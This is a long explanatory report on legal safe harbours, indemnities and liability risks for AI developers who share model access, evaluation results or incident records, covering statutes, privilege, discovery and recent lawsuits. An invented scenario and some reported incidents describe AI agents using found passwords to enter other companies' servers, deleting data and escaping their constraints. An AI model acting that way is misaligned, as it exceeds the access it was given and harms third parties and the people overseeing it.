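# Legal safe harbours and indemnities for AI developers who share model access or incident data

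## What do AI developers share, and what kinds of legal protection are there?

Legal safe harbours and indemnities for AI developers are rules and contracts that lower a company's legal risk when it lets outsiders test its AI models or tells them what has gone wrong. A safe harbour is a rule that protects a party from a legal consequence if it meets stated conditions. An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses or legal claims. Interest in both exists because the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hold most of the information about how those systems fail, and that information can help someone sue them or a regulator fine them.

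*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on modelling AI risk asked what would protect a developer from the consequences of disclosing a danger before it has a fix. Without protection, the paper argues, people may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists antitrust law, liability and contract terms among the barriers to sharing between AI companies. These claims offer reasons why developers might stay silent, but they do not establish whether a change in the law would remove those reasons.

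### What developers hand over, and to whom

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access by how much of a model's internals a tester can see. With black-box access, the tester can only send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives the tester all the internals and the ability to retrain the model. A developer may also supply a version without the usual refusals, or a model it has not yet released, and it decides how long the tester gets. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

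Some requests cover the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors see how a firm trains its models and allocates its computing power, read its governance records and interview its staff.

Incident data are records of harm, security breaches, loss of control or near misses involving an AI system. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, describes two existing public collections: the AI Incident Database, which gathers publicly reported harms, and the AI Vulnerability Database, which takes submissions from users. Such collections depend on what outsiders have noticed, while a developer's own logs can include near misses that nobody outside the company saw.

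Evaluation results are the findings of tests run by the developer or an outsider. They are easier to share in part than access is. Brundage and colleagues propose that a company's board, and in some cases its regulators, receive the full audit report, that other government bodies receive a lightly redacted version, and that the public receive a summary the auditor has confirmed is fair.

Recipients differ in what they can do with the material developers share. Other developers can fix the same flaw in their own models, or copy a design. Government institutes, chiefly UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models but don't regulate them, whereas a regulator can open a case. Paid evaluators work under contract, while independent researchers often have no agreement with the developer beyond the terms of service that every customer accepts. Journalists and claimants'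 lawyers can also see anything that is made public.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments, usually before an incident occurs. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred, usually because a law or an agreement requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it. The developer's own technical, legal and security staff lead this work, sometimes with outside lawyers and forensic consultants.

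Each activity raises a different legal concern. Companies that share findings with competitors have to consider antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. When the law requires a company to report, protection can affect only how much the company writes and how frankly. Incident response produces lawyers' memos, which the company wants to keep privileged. Privilege is a right to withhold a document or communication from a court, and the company can lose it by showing the document to outsiders.

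The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will "rationally limit what they share" if telling a sharing group about a flaw creates a duty to report it to a regulator. The Forum's members would bear that duty, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the incentive they describe is real. A reporting duty can also come with protections for the reporter. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, points to EU aviation rules that combine mandatory reporting with non-punitive treatment of the reporter and the removal of identifying details. It suggests a similar approach for the incident reports that the EU's AI Act requires.

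### An invented incident

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent, a model that operates computers by itself, to repair its billing system. The agent finds a password in an old file, logs into a plumbing wholesaler's server, and deletes order records while tidying up. The wholesaler, which has no contract with anyone involved, loses $2 million of business.

The developer uses its logs to trace the deletion. It also finds the result of a test from a month earlier, in which the same agent used a password it had found in a simulated network. The developer reports both findings to a government agency. The wholesaler wants its money back, a regulator is considering a fine, and a journalist wants to write about the incident. A rival developer wants to know how the agent works and which test caught the fault.

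### What each protection changes

The term "safe harbour" is too loose to determine what any of these parties can do. Lawyers use it constantly, but *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors* (Davies, 2026) observes that Congress almost never labels a statutory provision that way. FindLaw's *Safe Harbor* entry covers anything that provides protection, "as from a penalty or liability".

In writing about AI, "safe harbour" often means protecting researchers from legal action by developers, rather than protecting developers themselves. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith. HackerOne, a security firm, has since published a framework to authorise such research, according to MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*. Protection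 for researchers has also been better received. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments on AI accountability, some commenters doubted that developers should be shielded from liability for harm, while a number wanted protection for researchers and perhaps auditors, according to NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024).

Legal protections differ in what they restrict and whom they restrict, and several cover only the act of sharing. A disclosure exemption keeps information held by government from being released through public-records requests. A use restriction forbids others to use a report against the party that submitted it. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 has both. Its use restriction stops governments from regulating a company with information they obtained solely through its report. A regulator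 can still act on the facts if it learns them another way, or if it accepts the same report as meeting its own reporting rules. A company that doesn't report until the agency subpoenas it risks losing the protection, because the agency may then pass the facts to prosecutors or regulators.

A use restriction can also apply in lawsuits. The 2022 act bars the report, and any draft or memo the company wrote solely to prepare it, from evidence and from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents. Under such a rule, the wholesaler could still demand the agent's logs and the old test result, because the developer did not create them for the report. The act also preserves privilege, so a company can include its lawyers' analysis in the report without giving up the right to withhold that analysis from a court.

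The U.S. Code also bars lawsuits over the sharing itself, under the 2022 act and, for cyber threat information, under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. This protection is narrow. It blocks a suit by someone who objects to the company sending the report, such as a customer whose confidential details were in it, but not a suit by the wholesaler over its deleted orders. The 2015 act also lets private companies exchange cyber threat indicators and defensive measures without breaking antitrust law.

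A promise not to sue binds only the party that makes it. IRMI's *Covenant Not to Sue*, an entry in an insurance reference work, contrasts it with a release, which destroys the legal claim. The promise leaves the claim in existence and restricts the holder's right to file it, so someone who takes over the claim may be free to sue. A regulator or the software company that hired the agent could make the developer such a promise, but the wholesaler has no reason to unless someone pays it.

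The remaining protections concern liability for the harm itself. A reduced penalty leaves the developer liable but lowers the sum it must pay. Conditional immunity frees the developer from liability in return for testing, certification or disclosure. A legislature can write this immunity as an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim if the party being sued proves it. The developer would have to show the court that it had run the required tests. Cybersecurity law has similar protections. *Reducing Your Exposure*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a growing number of US state laws that limit civil liability for organisations with qualifying security programmes, in some cases by sparing them punitive damages.

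To indemnify someone is to secure them against loss or compensate them for it, according to Merriam-Webster. With an indemnity, the wholesaler can still sue the developer, win and collect damages, but a government, an insurer or the software company covers the bill.

Taken one at a time, the protections would leave the four parties able to do the following. (Ordinary records law may let the agency withhold trade secrets in any case.)

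| Protection | Wholesaler | Regulator | Journalist | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sue; demand report and logs | Act on the report | Request the report | Request the report |
| Disclosure exemption | Sue; demand report and logs | Act on the report | Seek other sources | Seek other sources |
| Use restriction, courts included | Sue; demand logs but not the report | Act only on facts found elsewhere | Request the report | Request the report |
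| Privilege preserved | Sue; demand all but the lawyers' analysis | Act on the report | Request the report | Request the report |
| Bar on suits over sharing | Sue over the deleted orders | Act on the report | Request the report | Request the report |
| Promise not to sue, from the regulator | Sue; demand report and logs | Bring no case | Request the report | Request the report |
| Reduced penalty | Sue; perhaps collect less | Impose a smaller fine | Request the report | Request the report |
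| Antitrust exemption | Sue; demand report and logs | Act, except against the exchange | Request the report | Receive it from the developer |
| Conditional immunity | Nothing, if the developer met the conditions | Act, unless the law also covers fines | Request the report | Request the report |
| Indemnity | Sue and collect; someone else pays | Act on the report | Request the report | Request the report |

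Only conditional immunity removes the wholesaler's claim, because it protects the developer from liability for the harm rather than just protecting the act of sharing. A proposal called a "safe harbour" may do either. Protecting the act of sharing can still weaken a claim if it limits the available proof. NTIA points out that people harmed by AI systems often cannot show that a system caused the harm, or do not know that one was involved. If a use restriction covered the logs as well as the report, the wholesaler could still sue but would have little evidence.

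The cyber statutes are an imperfect model for another reason. The 2022 act calls the reporting company "the victim" and requires the agency to remove its name before passing information on. In the invented incident, the victim is the wholesaler, and the company that files the report may be at fault. Everyone else gives up more when the law shields a report from the company whose product broke in than when it shields a report from the company that was broken into.

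Immunity and indemnity both spare the developer the $2 million loss. Immunity leaves it with the wholesaler, while an indemnity moves it to a payer who agreed to cover it, or to taxpayers if the payer is a government. Both create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. An indemnified developer still goes through the lawsuit, including discovery and press coverage, so an indemnity does little for a company that fears exposure more than damages.

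### Which developers count as reluctant

A reluctant developer is one that has declined to share or shares less than others ask of it. Reluctance depends on the information and the recipient. The same company might give a paid evaluator weeks with an unreleased model but refuse to show a regulator its incident logs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a mild case. xAI wrote in its safety framework that it "may" give outside testers and government agencies unredacted information "as necessities dictate", and the assessment scored the company at 25% for sharing information with industry peers and government. This wording shows an unwillingness to commit, but it is compatible with generous sharing or with none.

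It is harder to show that a developer has fallen short when the request is vague. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues observe that it does not specify what this means in practice.

Companies also have reasons other than legal risk to withhold data or access. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), a study of autonomous driving companies, found that people worried about what crash data might reveal about liability, but also that companies treated the data as a competitive advantage, partly because of the labour needed to process it. For AI developers, Charnock and colleagues add the danger of leaks and a shortage of staff to supervise testers. A disclosure exemption helps somewhat with leaks, but none of the protections provides more staff.

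Under a voluntary scheme, companies can still decline to share. The 2015 act says explicitly that a company incurs no liability for choosing not to take part. The number of companies that accept a protection is therefore a poor measure of its effect, since a developer that already sent reports can receive immunity without sharing anything more. A protection increases sharing only if a developer hands over something it would otherwise have kept.

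## What legal risks does a developer take on by sharing?

Once someone writes a finding down, a claimant in an injury suit can demand the document in discovery, and it can help prove that the developer knew of the danger. These are the two legal risks that matter most in such a suit, and both exist before the developer shares anything. Sharing can make both worse. It also creates other risks, which depend on whether the recipient is a regulator, a rival, an outside evaluator or the public.

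*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four obstacles to developers reporting safety information: legal liability, intellectual property, damage to reputation, and the fear that competitors will not take the same risk. The paper does not estimate the size of the legal liability, which varies a good deal from one rule to the next.

### Discovery and proof of knowledge

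Discovery in a US lawsuit reaches any relevant document that is not privileged, as long as the burden is proportionate to the case, whether or not the company has ever shown the document to an outsider. Courts have applied this broadly in the copyright suits that news publishers and authors brought against OpenAI, ordering the company to produce material it had not volunteered. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order for 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). In March Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more, along with portions of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In May she ordered OpenAI to give the same claimants testimony from its separate trial against Elon Musk,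 according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026).

Sharing adds to a developer's legal exposure. A claimant can subpoena the outside evaluator, and the developer's routine deletion schedule does not cover the copy on the evaluator's server. Publication also helps the claimant write a complaint with enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss, often before discovery has produced much. OpenAI, for example, publishes reports called system cards with its models, and a claimant's lawyer can read them for free. Several of them describe its outside red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail), according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

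If a developer's tests revealed a risk of the harm alleged in a lawsuit, the claimant will almost certainly demand the test report. To win on negligence, a claimant has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable danger, and a report describing the danger makes it hard for the developer to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The same report can support a claim for punitive damages. California, where many of the injury suits against OpenAI are pending, allows punitive damages on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes conscious disregard for other people's safety. Strict product liability depends less on what the developer knew, because the question is whether the product was defective.

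Claimants already use developers' internal records as evidence. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, pointed to OpenAI's documentation of the themes in his conversations as evidence that it could have intervened, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Other complaints cite OpenAI's preparedness team, which acknowledged that the testing of GPT-4o had been "squeezed", according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*.

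Outside testing can also put a developer on notice of a flaw that its own staff had missed, from the day the evaluator's report arrives. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. But not knowing about a flaw is a poor defence if a reasonable developer would have tested. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents several families suing OpenAI, argues that the company bypassed meaningful safety testing of GPT-4o.

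### Loss of privilege

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, while work-product protection covers material prepared for litigation. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke explain how a court would probably apply privilege to a red-team report. When they wrote, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was in force and no court had ruled directly on the question.

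A court deciding whether a test is privileged would first ask why the company ran it. Most courts look for the dominant purpose, so a test of general performance would probably not be privileged even if a lawyer sat in on it. Eichen and colleagues recommend the approach that the retailer Target took after a data breach. It ran two investigations, one for business purposes and one under outside counsel, and the court held that the lawyers' investigation was privileged. An AI developer could likewise have one team test the model's performance and a different team, hired by outside counsel, look for legal liability.

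Later rulings are consistent with this advice, although none concerns a safety evaluation. *The Discoverability of Artificial Intelligence Prompts* (Inside Class Actions, 2026) describes two cases, one of them against Anthropic, in which courts treated lawyers' prompts to AI systems and the resulting outputs as work product. In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in February 2026, a defendant had used a chatbot on his own initiative and later sent the results to his lawyers. The judge held that sending them did not make them privileged, but suggested that the answer might have differed if counsel had directed the work, according to White & Case's *Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product*. In the copyright litigation, Judge Wang rejected OpenAI's confidentiality claims for most of a set of Slack messages and emails because they were not legal advice, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI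 Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). Ordinary safety testing by engineers or a paid evaluator was therefore probably never privileged, in which case sharing it forfeits no privilege.

A developer that shares testing commissioned by its lawyers could lose legal privilege over more than it shared. Showing a report to someone without a common legal interest waives the privilege, and Eichen and colleagues include regulators among such people. The waiver can extend to related documents the company held back. Courts consider whether the company disclosed for tactical advantage, whether it revealed only the favourable results and how much detail it gave. A short summary sent to an agency could therefore expose the full report and the lawyers' notes on it. Work-product protection is harder to lose. A company generally loses it only by showing the material to an opponent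 or making it likely that an opponent will see it, but a regulator considering a case may count as an opponent.

Eichen and colleagues conclude that the safest course is to give regulators and the public nothing from the exercise, or as little as possible. A developer that follows this advice will disappoint almost everyone who asks it for safety information, and it still will not have complete secrecy, because privilege protects the document but not the underlying facts. Opposing counsel can question an engineer under oath about what the model did, even if the engineer learned it only from a privileged report.

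### Records requests, enforcement and deception claims

Once a report reaches a US federal agency, anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts confidential commercial information, and the Supreme Court held in 2019 that this covers information a company customarily and actually keeps private, at least where the government has promised to keep it private too. An unpublished evaluation would often qualify. The technical content is therefore likely to stay private, but a journalist may still learn that the report exists and when it arrived, and a claimant's lawyer would then know what to ask for. State records laws differ, so the risk of sharing with a state agency is harder to judge.

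A regulator can open a case based on a report it reads, unless a use restriction applies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 3 August, Iowa's attorney general was leading 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). In their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), the states cited Hugging Face's interim technical report for the claim that the agent had carried out more than 17,000 actions. The attorneys general also told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Three weeks later, Alabama announced a subpoena in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

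The technical report in that letter came from Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's agents had attacked. According to the attorneys general, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and called the FBI before OpenAI knew its own system was responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the facts from regulators by staying silent. Disclosure increases enforcement risk more when only the developer knows what happened, as with a near miss in an internal test.

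The consequences can include restrictions on a developer's products as well as fines. Florida asked a court on 28 September to restrict ChatGPT in the state, citing incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints and entered other people's servers, as Sutton (2026) reports in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*. The state wants OpenAI barred from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* lists the request as under deliberation. Two days after the filing, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants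 including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

Consumer-protection law forbids companies from misleading customers about things that matter to their decisions. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state responds "Not so" to OpenAI's marketing, a parental-controls page that described ChatGPT as "built with safety in mind", according to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*. Unfounded safety claims are also the main charge in suits that eight more states filed on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

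A worrying test result contradicts a developer's reassuring web page whether or not the developer shares the result. If the developer sends it to a regulator in confidence, the regulator can compare it with the web page and see the contradiction. Publishing the result prominently weakens a claim that the developer deceived customers, because they then know what the developer knows. The developer is exposed when it tells the government one thing privately and customers another, and it can avoid this by correcting the web page.

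Investors can bring a similar claim if a false or misleading statement matters to the value of their shares. Listed companies such as Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are easier targets because a fall in the share price gives many investors a measurable loss at once. But for a company that large, a test result would have to be serious enough to affect the value of the whole business. None of the suits discussed here is a securities case, so this risk is more speculative than the risk of consumer claims.

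### Rivals, trade secrets and other people's data

Under US antitrust law, courts usually judge exchanges of information by their likely effect on the market, and they are most suspicious of exchanges about prices and production plans. Telling a rival how someone bypassed a model's refusals should be fairly safe. Sharing a testing schedule is riskier because it may reveal a release date, and agreeing with the rival to postpone a release is riskier still. Private claimants who win collect three times their damages, so even an unlikely case can worry a company's lawyers.

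AI users have brought a proposed class action accusing the leading AI platforms of breaking antitrust law through their collaboration. A federal judge in California refused to separate SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, from the other defendants, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The ruling was procedural and does little to settle whether safety exchanges are lawful. But it makes the fear of being sued harder to dismiss, and it helps explain the interest in a proposed antitrust exemption for AI safety work.

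A trade secret is information that has value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Disclosure under a confidentiality agreement normally preserves the secret, but publication permanently ends it. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share information about risks, incidents and mitigations with rivals, but disclose architecture and training methods only to governments. This would also reduce the antitrust risk. Most incident reports describe what a model did and reveal little about how to build it, so the risk to trade secrets is small for reports and much larger for white-box access.

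Incident records can also contain other people's confidential information, such as a user's medical history or a business customer's documents, which privacy statutes or the customer's contract may forbid the developer to share. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, reports that when Judge Wang ordered the additional logs in March 2026, she told the parties to agree on a protocol for removing identifying details. A developer that volunteers the same logs to an evaluator has no court order to point to if a user objects. Removing names helps, but the contents of a long conversation can still identify the person who wrote it.

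### One test result, from the tester to a jury

In the previous section's invented incident, an AI agent deleted a plumbing wholesaler's order records a month after a test showed it using a password it had found. Suppose an outside evaluator ran that test.

1. The evaluator sends its report to the developer. The developer now knows of the flaw, and a future claimant can demand the report from either of them. Privilege applies only if lawyers commissioned the test in order to give legal advice.
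2. The developer's engineers discuss the result in a chat channel, and one of them writes that a fix would delay the launch. This message is discoverable too, and it may do more damage than the report.
3. The developer launches the agent with a web page calling it safe for business systems. Customers and state attorneys general may now have a deception claim.
4. The developer sends the report to a federal agency. Any privilege is probably gone. Records law applies, and so does the agency's power to investigate if it has one. Customer data in the transcripts may put the developer in breach of contract.
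5. Two rival developers receive a version of the report. Antitrust law applies to the exchange, and the trade secrets survive only if the rivals have agreed to keep them.
6. The agent deletes the wholesaler's records and the wholesaler sues. Its lawyers demand the report from the developer and subpoena the evaluator.
7. The judge decides what the jury may see. Under the federal rules of evidence, the report may be inadmissible hearsay if the wholesaler offers it to prove that the agent misuses passwords. The hearsay rule does not stop the wholesaler from using it to show that the developer had been warned.
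8. The jury considers the report when it decides whether the harm was foreseeable and, if the wholesaler seeks punitive damages, whether the developer consciously ignored the danger.

The jury would have seen the report even if the developer had not shared it with the agency or the rivals. Sharing it added other risks and might have alerted the wholesaler's lawyers sooner.

The Federal Rules of Evidence bar a claimant from using a later repair to prove negligence, because companies would otherwise hesitate to fix things. Many courts don't extend that protection to the investigation behind the repair, so a jury might never hear about the patch but still read the incident report the developer wrote after the deletion, including its analysis of why the patch was needed.

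### The lawsuits of 2025 and 2026

US courts have been letting claims over harmful software go forward. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) reports that a jury found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction trial in March 2026, with roughly 2,000 other suits waiting on the outcome. By August, the parties were arguing over whether to combine the second and third test trials (Law360, *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*). Meta settled with state attorneys general that month, and Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the states' claims against OpenAI resemble those Meta had just resolved.

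AI companies may have less protection than social media companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from liability for what their users post, but *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) says the law is generally acknowledged not to cover text that a company's own model produces. *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* describes the first prominent case, which concerned a teenager's suicide after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. A federal court let the negligence and failure-to-warn claims proceed in 2025, but Character.AI later settled, so no jury decided what the company had known.

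OpenAI faces the most suits. In February 2026 a California judge coordinated 12 wrongful-death cases against it, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), and by June IBTimes UK put the number at 18 or more. A federal judge declined to dismiss or pause another case, in which the claimants allege that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. His reasons concerned overlap with state proceedings, so the ruling doesn't indicate whether OpenAI is liable. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and in September a federal judge returned the case to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

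OpenAI faces fewer separate legal theories than the number of complaints suggests. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight October state suits share the same counsel and contain large identical passages. None of the injury or consumer-protection suits against AI developers described here has produced a reported verdict. Still, a company lawyer deciding in late 2026 whether to approve an incident report would reasonably expect a claimant to read it one day.

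### Does fear of lawsuits explain the missing incident records?

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, expected companies and governments to contribute to a shared pool of records. After eight years, they have not done so in the way he hoped. In June 2026 he explained that cataloguing incidents means documenting harm, which a claimant must establish to sue for damages. A company that keeps candid accounts of its failures may be preparing evidence for its opponents. He argues that the firms best placed to understand AI failures are therefore also the most reluctant to document them.

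McGregor's argument is mainly about the risk of keeping internal records. If he is right, a rule protecting only the reports that companies send to government would apply too late, because companies would still fear the internal records behind those reports. He observes that many companies collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, without labelling them as harms. Avoiding that label gives little legal protection. A court deciding whether to order a company to produce a document considers whether it is relevant and whether it is privileged, and a bug report about a suicidal user is relevant whatever the company calls it.

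McGregor recommends that in-house lawyers translate incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. Eichen and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this would work reliably. Courts do not let a company shield routine business work by adding a lawyer to it, and the facts of an incident stay discoverable even when the lawyer's analysis is privileged. An instruction to engineers to stop an agent using stored passwords is a business document, and it would reveal a fair amount about what went wrong.

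Records can also help a defendant. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that in the Raine case OpenAI relied on the boy's full chat history to argue that ChatGPT did not cause his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A developer without good records cannot mount that defence.

As of mid-November 2026, no court is known to have used a shared evaluation or incident report against an AI developer. The closest examples are documents written by claimants and regulators. In the October suits, the eight states cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. This is the clearest sign so far that a developer's disclosures can be used against it in a complaint. However, a complaint is only an accusation, and the states would have had much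 of the same information from Hugging Face's report and the press.

The absence of a ruling is only mild reassurance, because most of these cases are young and a settlement can end a case before a judge rules on the evidence. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep incident records private, so the missing records do not prove that they fear legal consequences. McGregor's account of the incentive is convincing, but how much of the secrecy it explains is unknown.

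### The risk of staying silent

OpenAI is also being sued over information it did not pass on. In June 2025 its systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the lawsuits. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. Eight months later, the authorities say, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. Seven families sued in April 2026, and people who were at the school filed 30 more complaints in September, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The later complaints allege that OpenAI's public-relations side overruled investigators who wanted to alert the police. OpenAI says political and public-relations considerations played no part in the decision and that the executive the claimants name was not involved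 in it.

It is unsettled whether OpenAI had a legal duty to warn anyone. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is harder to make if an employee had written that the user's account looked dangerous, because the company would have to explain why it did nothing further.

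A developer can also be sued for concealing risks. Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving users about the dangers of ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks* (2026). Deleting the warnings would have made OpenAI's legal position worse, because a company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence. In the copyright litigation, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce messages that included discussions of deleting a dataset.

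Telling a government testing institute about a flaw would not by itself defeat a failure-to-warn claim, because any duty to warn would normally be owed to users or to the people in danger. The report would make it harder to allege that the developer hid the flaw. But if the developer did not also warn its customers, the report would be a dated record of what it knew when it failed to warn them.

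## When would legal protection change a developer's decision to share?

Legal protection changes a developer's decision only if legal risk is what keeps it from sharing. Some developers would lose by sharing even if nobody could sue them, and others gain enough to share without any protection. A simple formula separates these cases:

Net gain from sharing = B − K − (d × L)

B is the private benefit, such as free testing by a government institute, early warning of a flaw, or goodwill with customers. K is the commercial and practical downside, which includes exposed secrets, security risks, staff time and damage to reputation. Legal risk depends on d, how much sharing raises the chance of a successful claim, and L, what the developer loses if the claim succeeds. The developer shares if the result is positive.

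A use restriction lowers d by keeping the report away from claimants or regulators. An indemnity lowers the developer's share of L, but neither protection lowers K.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose sharing is worth $2 million to a developer and costs it $1 million in staff time and exposed secrets. Sharing also raises the chance of a successful $200 million claim against the developer by 2 percentage points, which adds an expected legal cost of $4 million. The developer would expect to lose $3 million by sharing, so it decides not to share.

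A use restriction that cuts d to 0.25 points reduces the expected legal cost to $0.5 million, leaving a net gain of $0.5 million, so the developer shares. The break-even value of d is 0.5 points. A weaker restriction that only halved the original risk would leave the developer with a net loss of $1 million, and it still wouldn't share.

A more secretive developer, for which K is $3 million, would still lose $1.5 million by sharing under the same use restriction. Even with a perfect restriction, where d is zero, it would lose $1 million.

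Conditional immunity is a stronger incentive to share because it also removes liability that the developer would face if it stayed silent. If each developer already has a 3% chance of losing $200 million, immunity is worth $6 million to it. That is enough to persuade even the secretive firm to share, but victims lose the same $6 million in expected payments.

An indemnity offered only to developers that share has a similar attraction. After a lawsuit, nobody can reliably say whether the claim succeeded because of the sharing, so the indemnity would probably have to cover liability the developer would have faced anyway. If it pays everything above the first $20 million, a developer that shares has a 5% chance of paying $20 million, an expected cost of $1 million, compared with $6 million if it doesn't share.

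| Protection | Net gain, K = $1m | Net gain, K = $3m | Expected payment to victims if the developer shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$3m | −$5m | $10m |
| Use restriction | +$0.5m | −$1.5m | $6.5m |
| Indemnity above $20m | +$6m | +$4m | $10m, of which the indemnifier pays $9m |
| Conditional immunity | +$7m | +$5m | $0 |

The table is based on the assumption that neither sharing nor protection affects how often harm occurs. Even so, it shows that immunity can be an expensive way to obtain information. With the use restriction in place, a grant of slightly more than $1.5 million would persuade the secretive developer to share, whereas immunity would cost victims $6 million for the same result.

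### How large is the legal risk from sharing?

The legal risk that sharing adds, d, is the least certain number in the formula. It may be small even when the developer's total legal risk is large, because plaintiffs can also obtain unshared test results through discovery. It is probably largest for near misses known only to the developer. It can be negative if an outside evaluator finds a flaw in time for the developer to fix it.

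Developers act on their own estimate of d, and their lawyers may overestimate it. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* lists perceived legal risk among the reasons firms withhold information about cyberattacks, alongside fears of helping competitors and of a drop in sales or share price. If the perceived risk is exaggerated, a clear statute could increase sharing without changing the outcome of many lawsuits. A vague statute that no court has interpreted might do little, even if courts would eventually read it as protecting the developer.

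The formula also treats a 2% chance of losing $200 million as the same as a guaranteed loss of $4 million. A company that could not survive the larger loss would pay more than $4 million to avoid the risk, so protection would matter more to it than the example suggests.

### Do developers learn less when they have to disclose?

The formula assumes the developer already has something to share. But legal rules also affect how hard the developer chooses to look for flaws.

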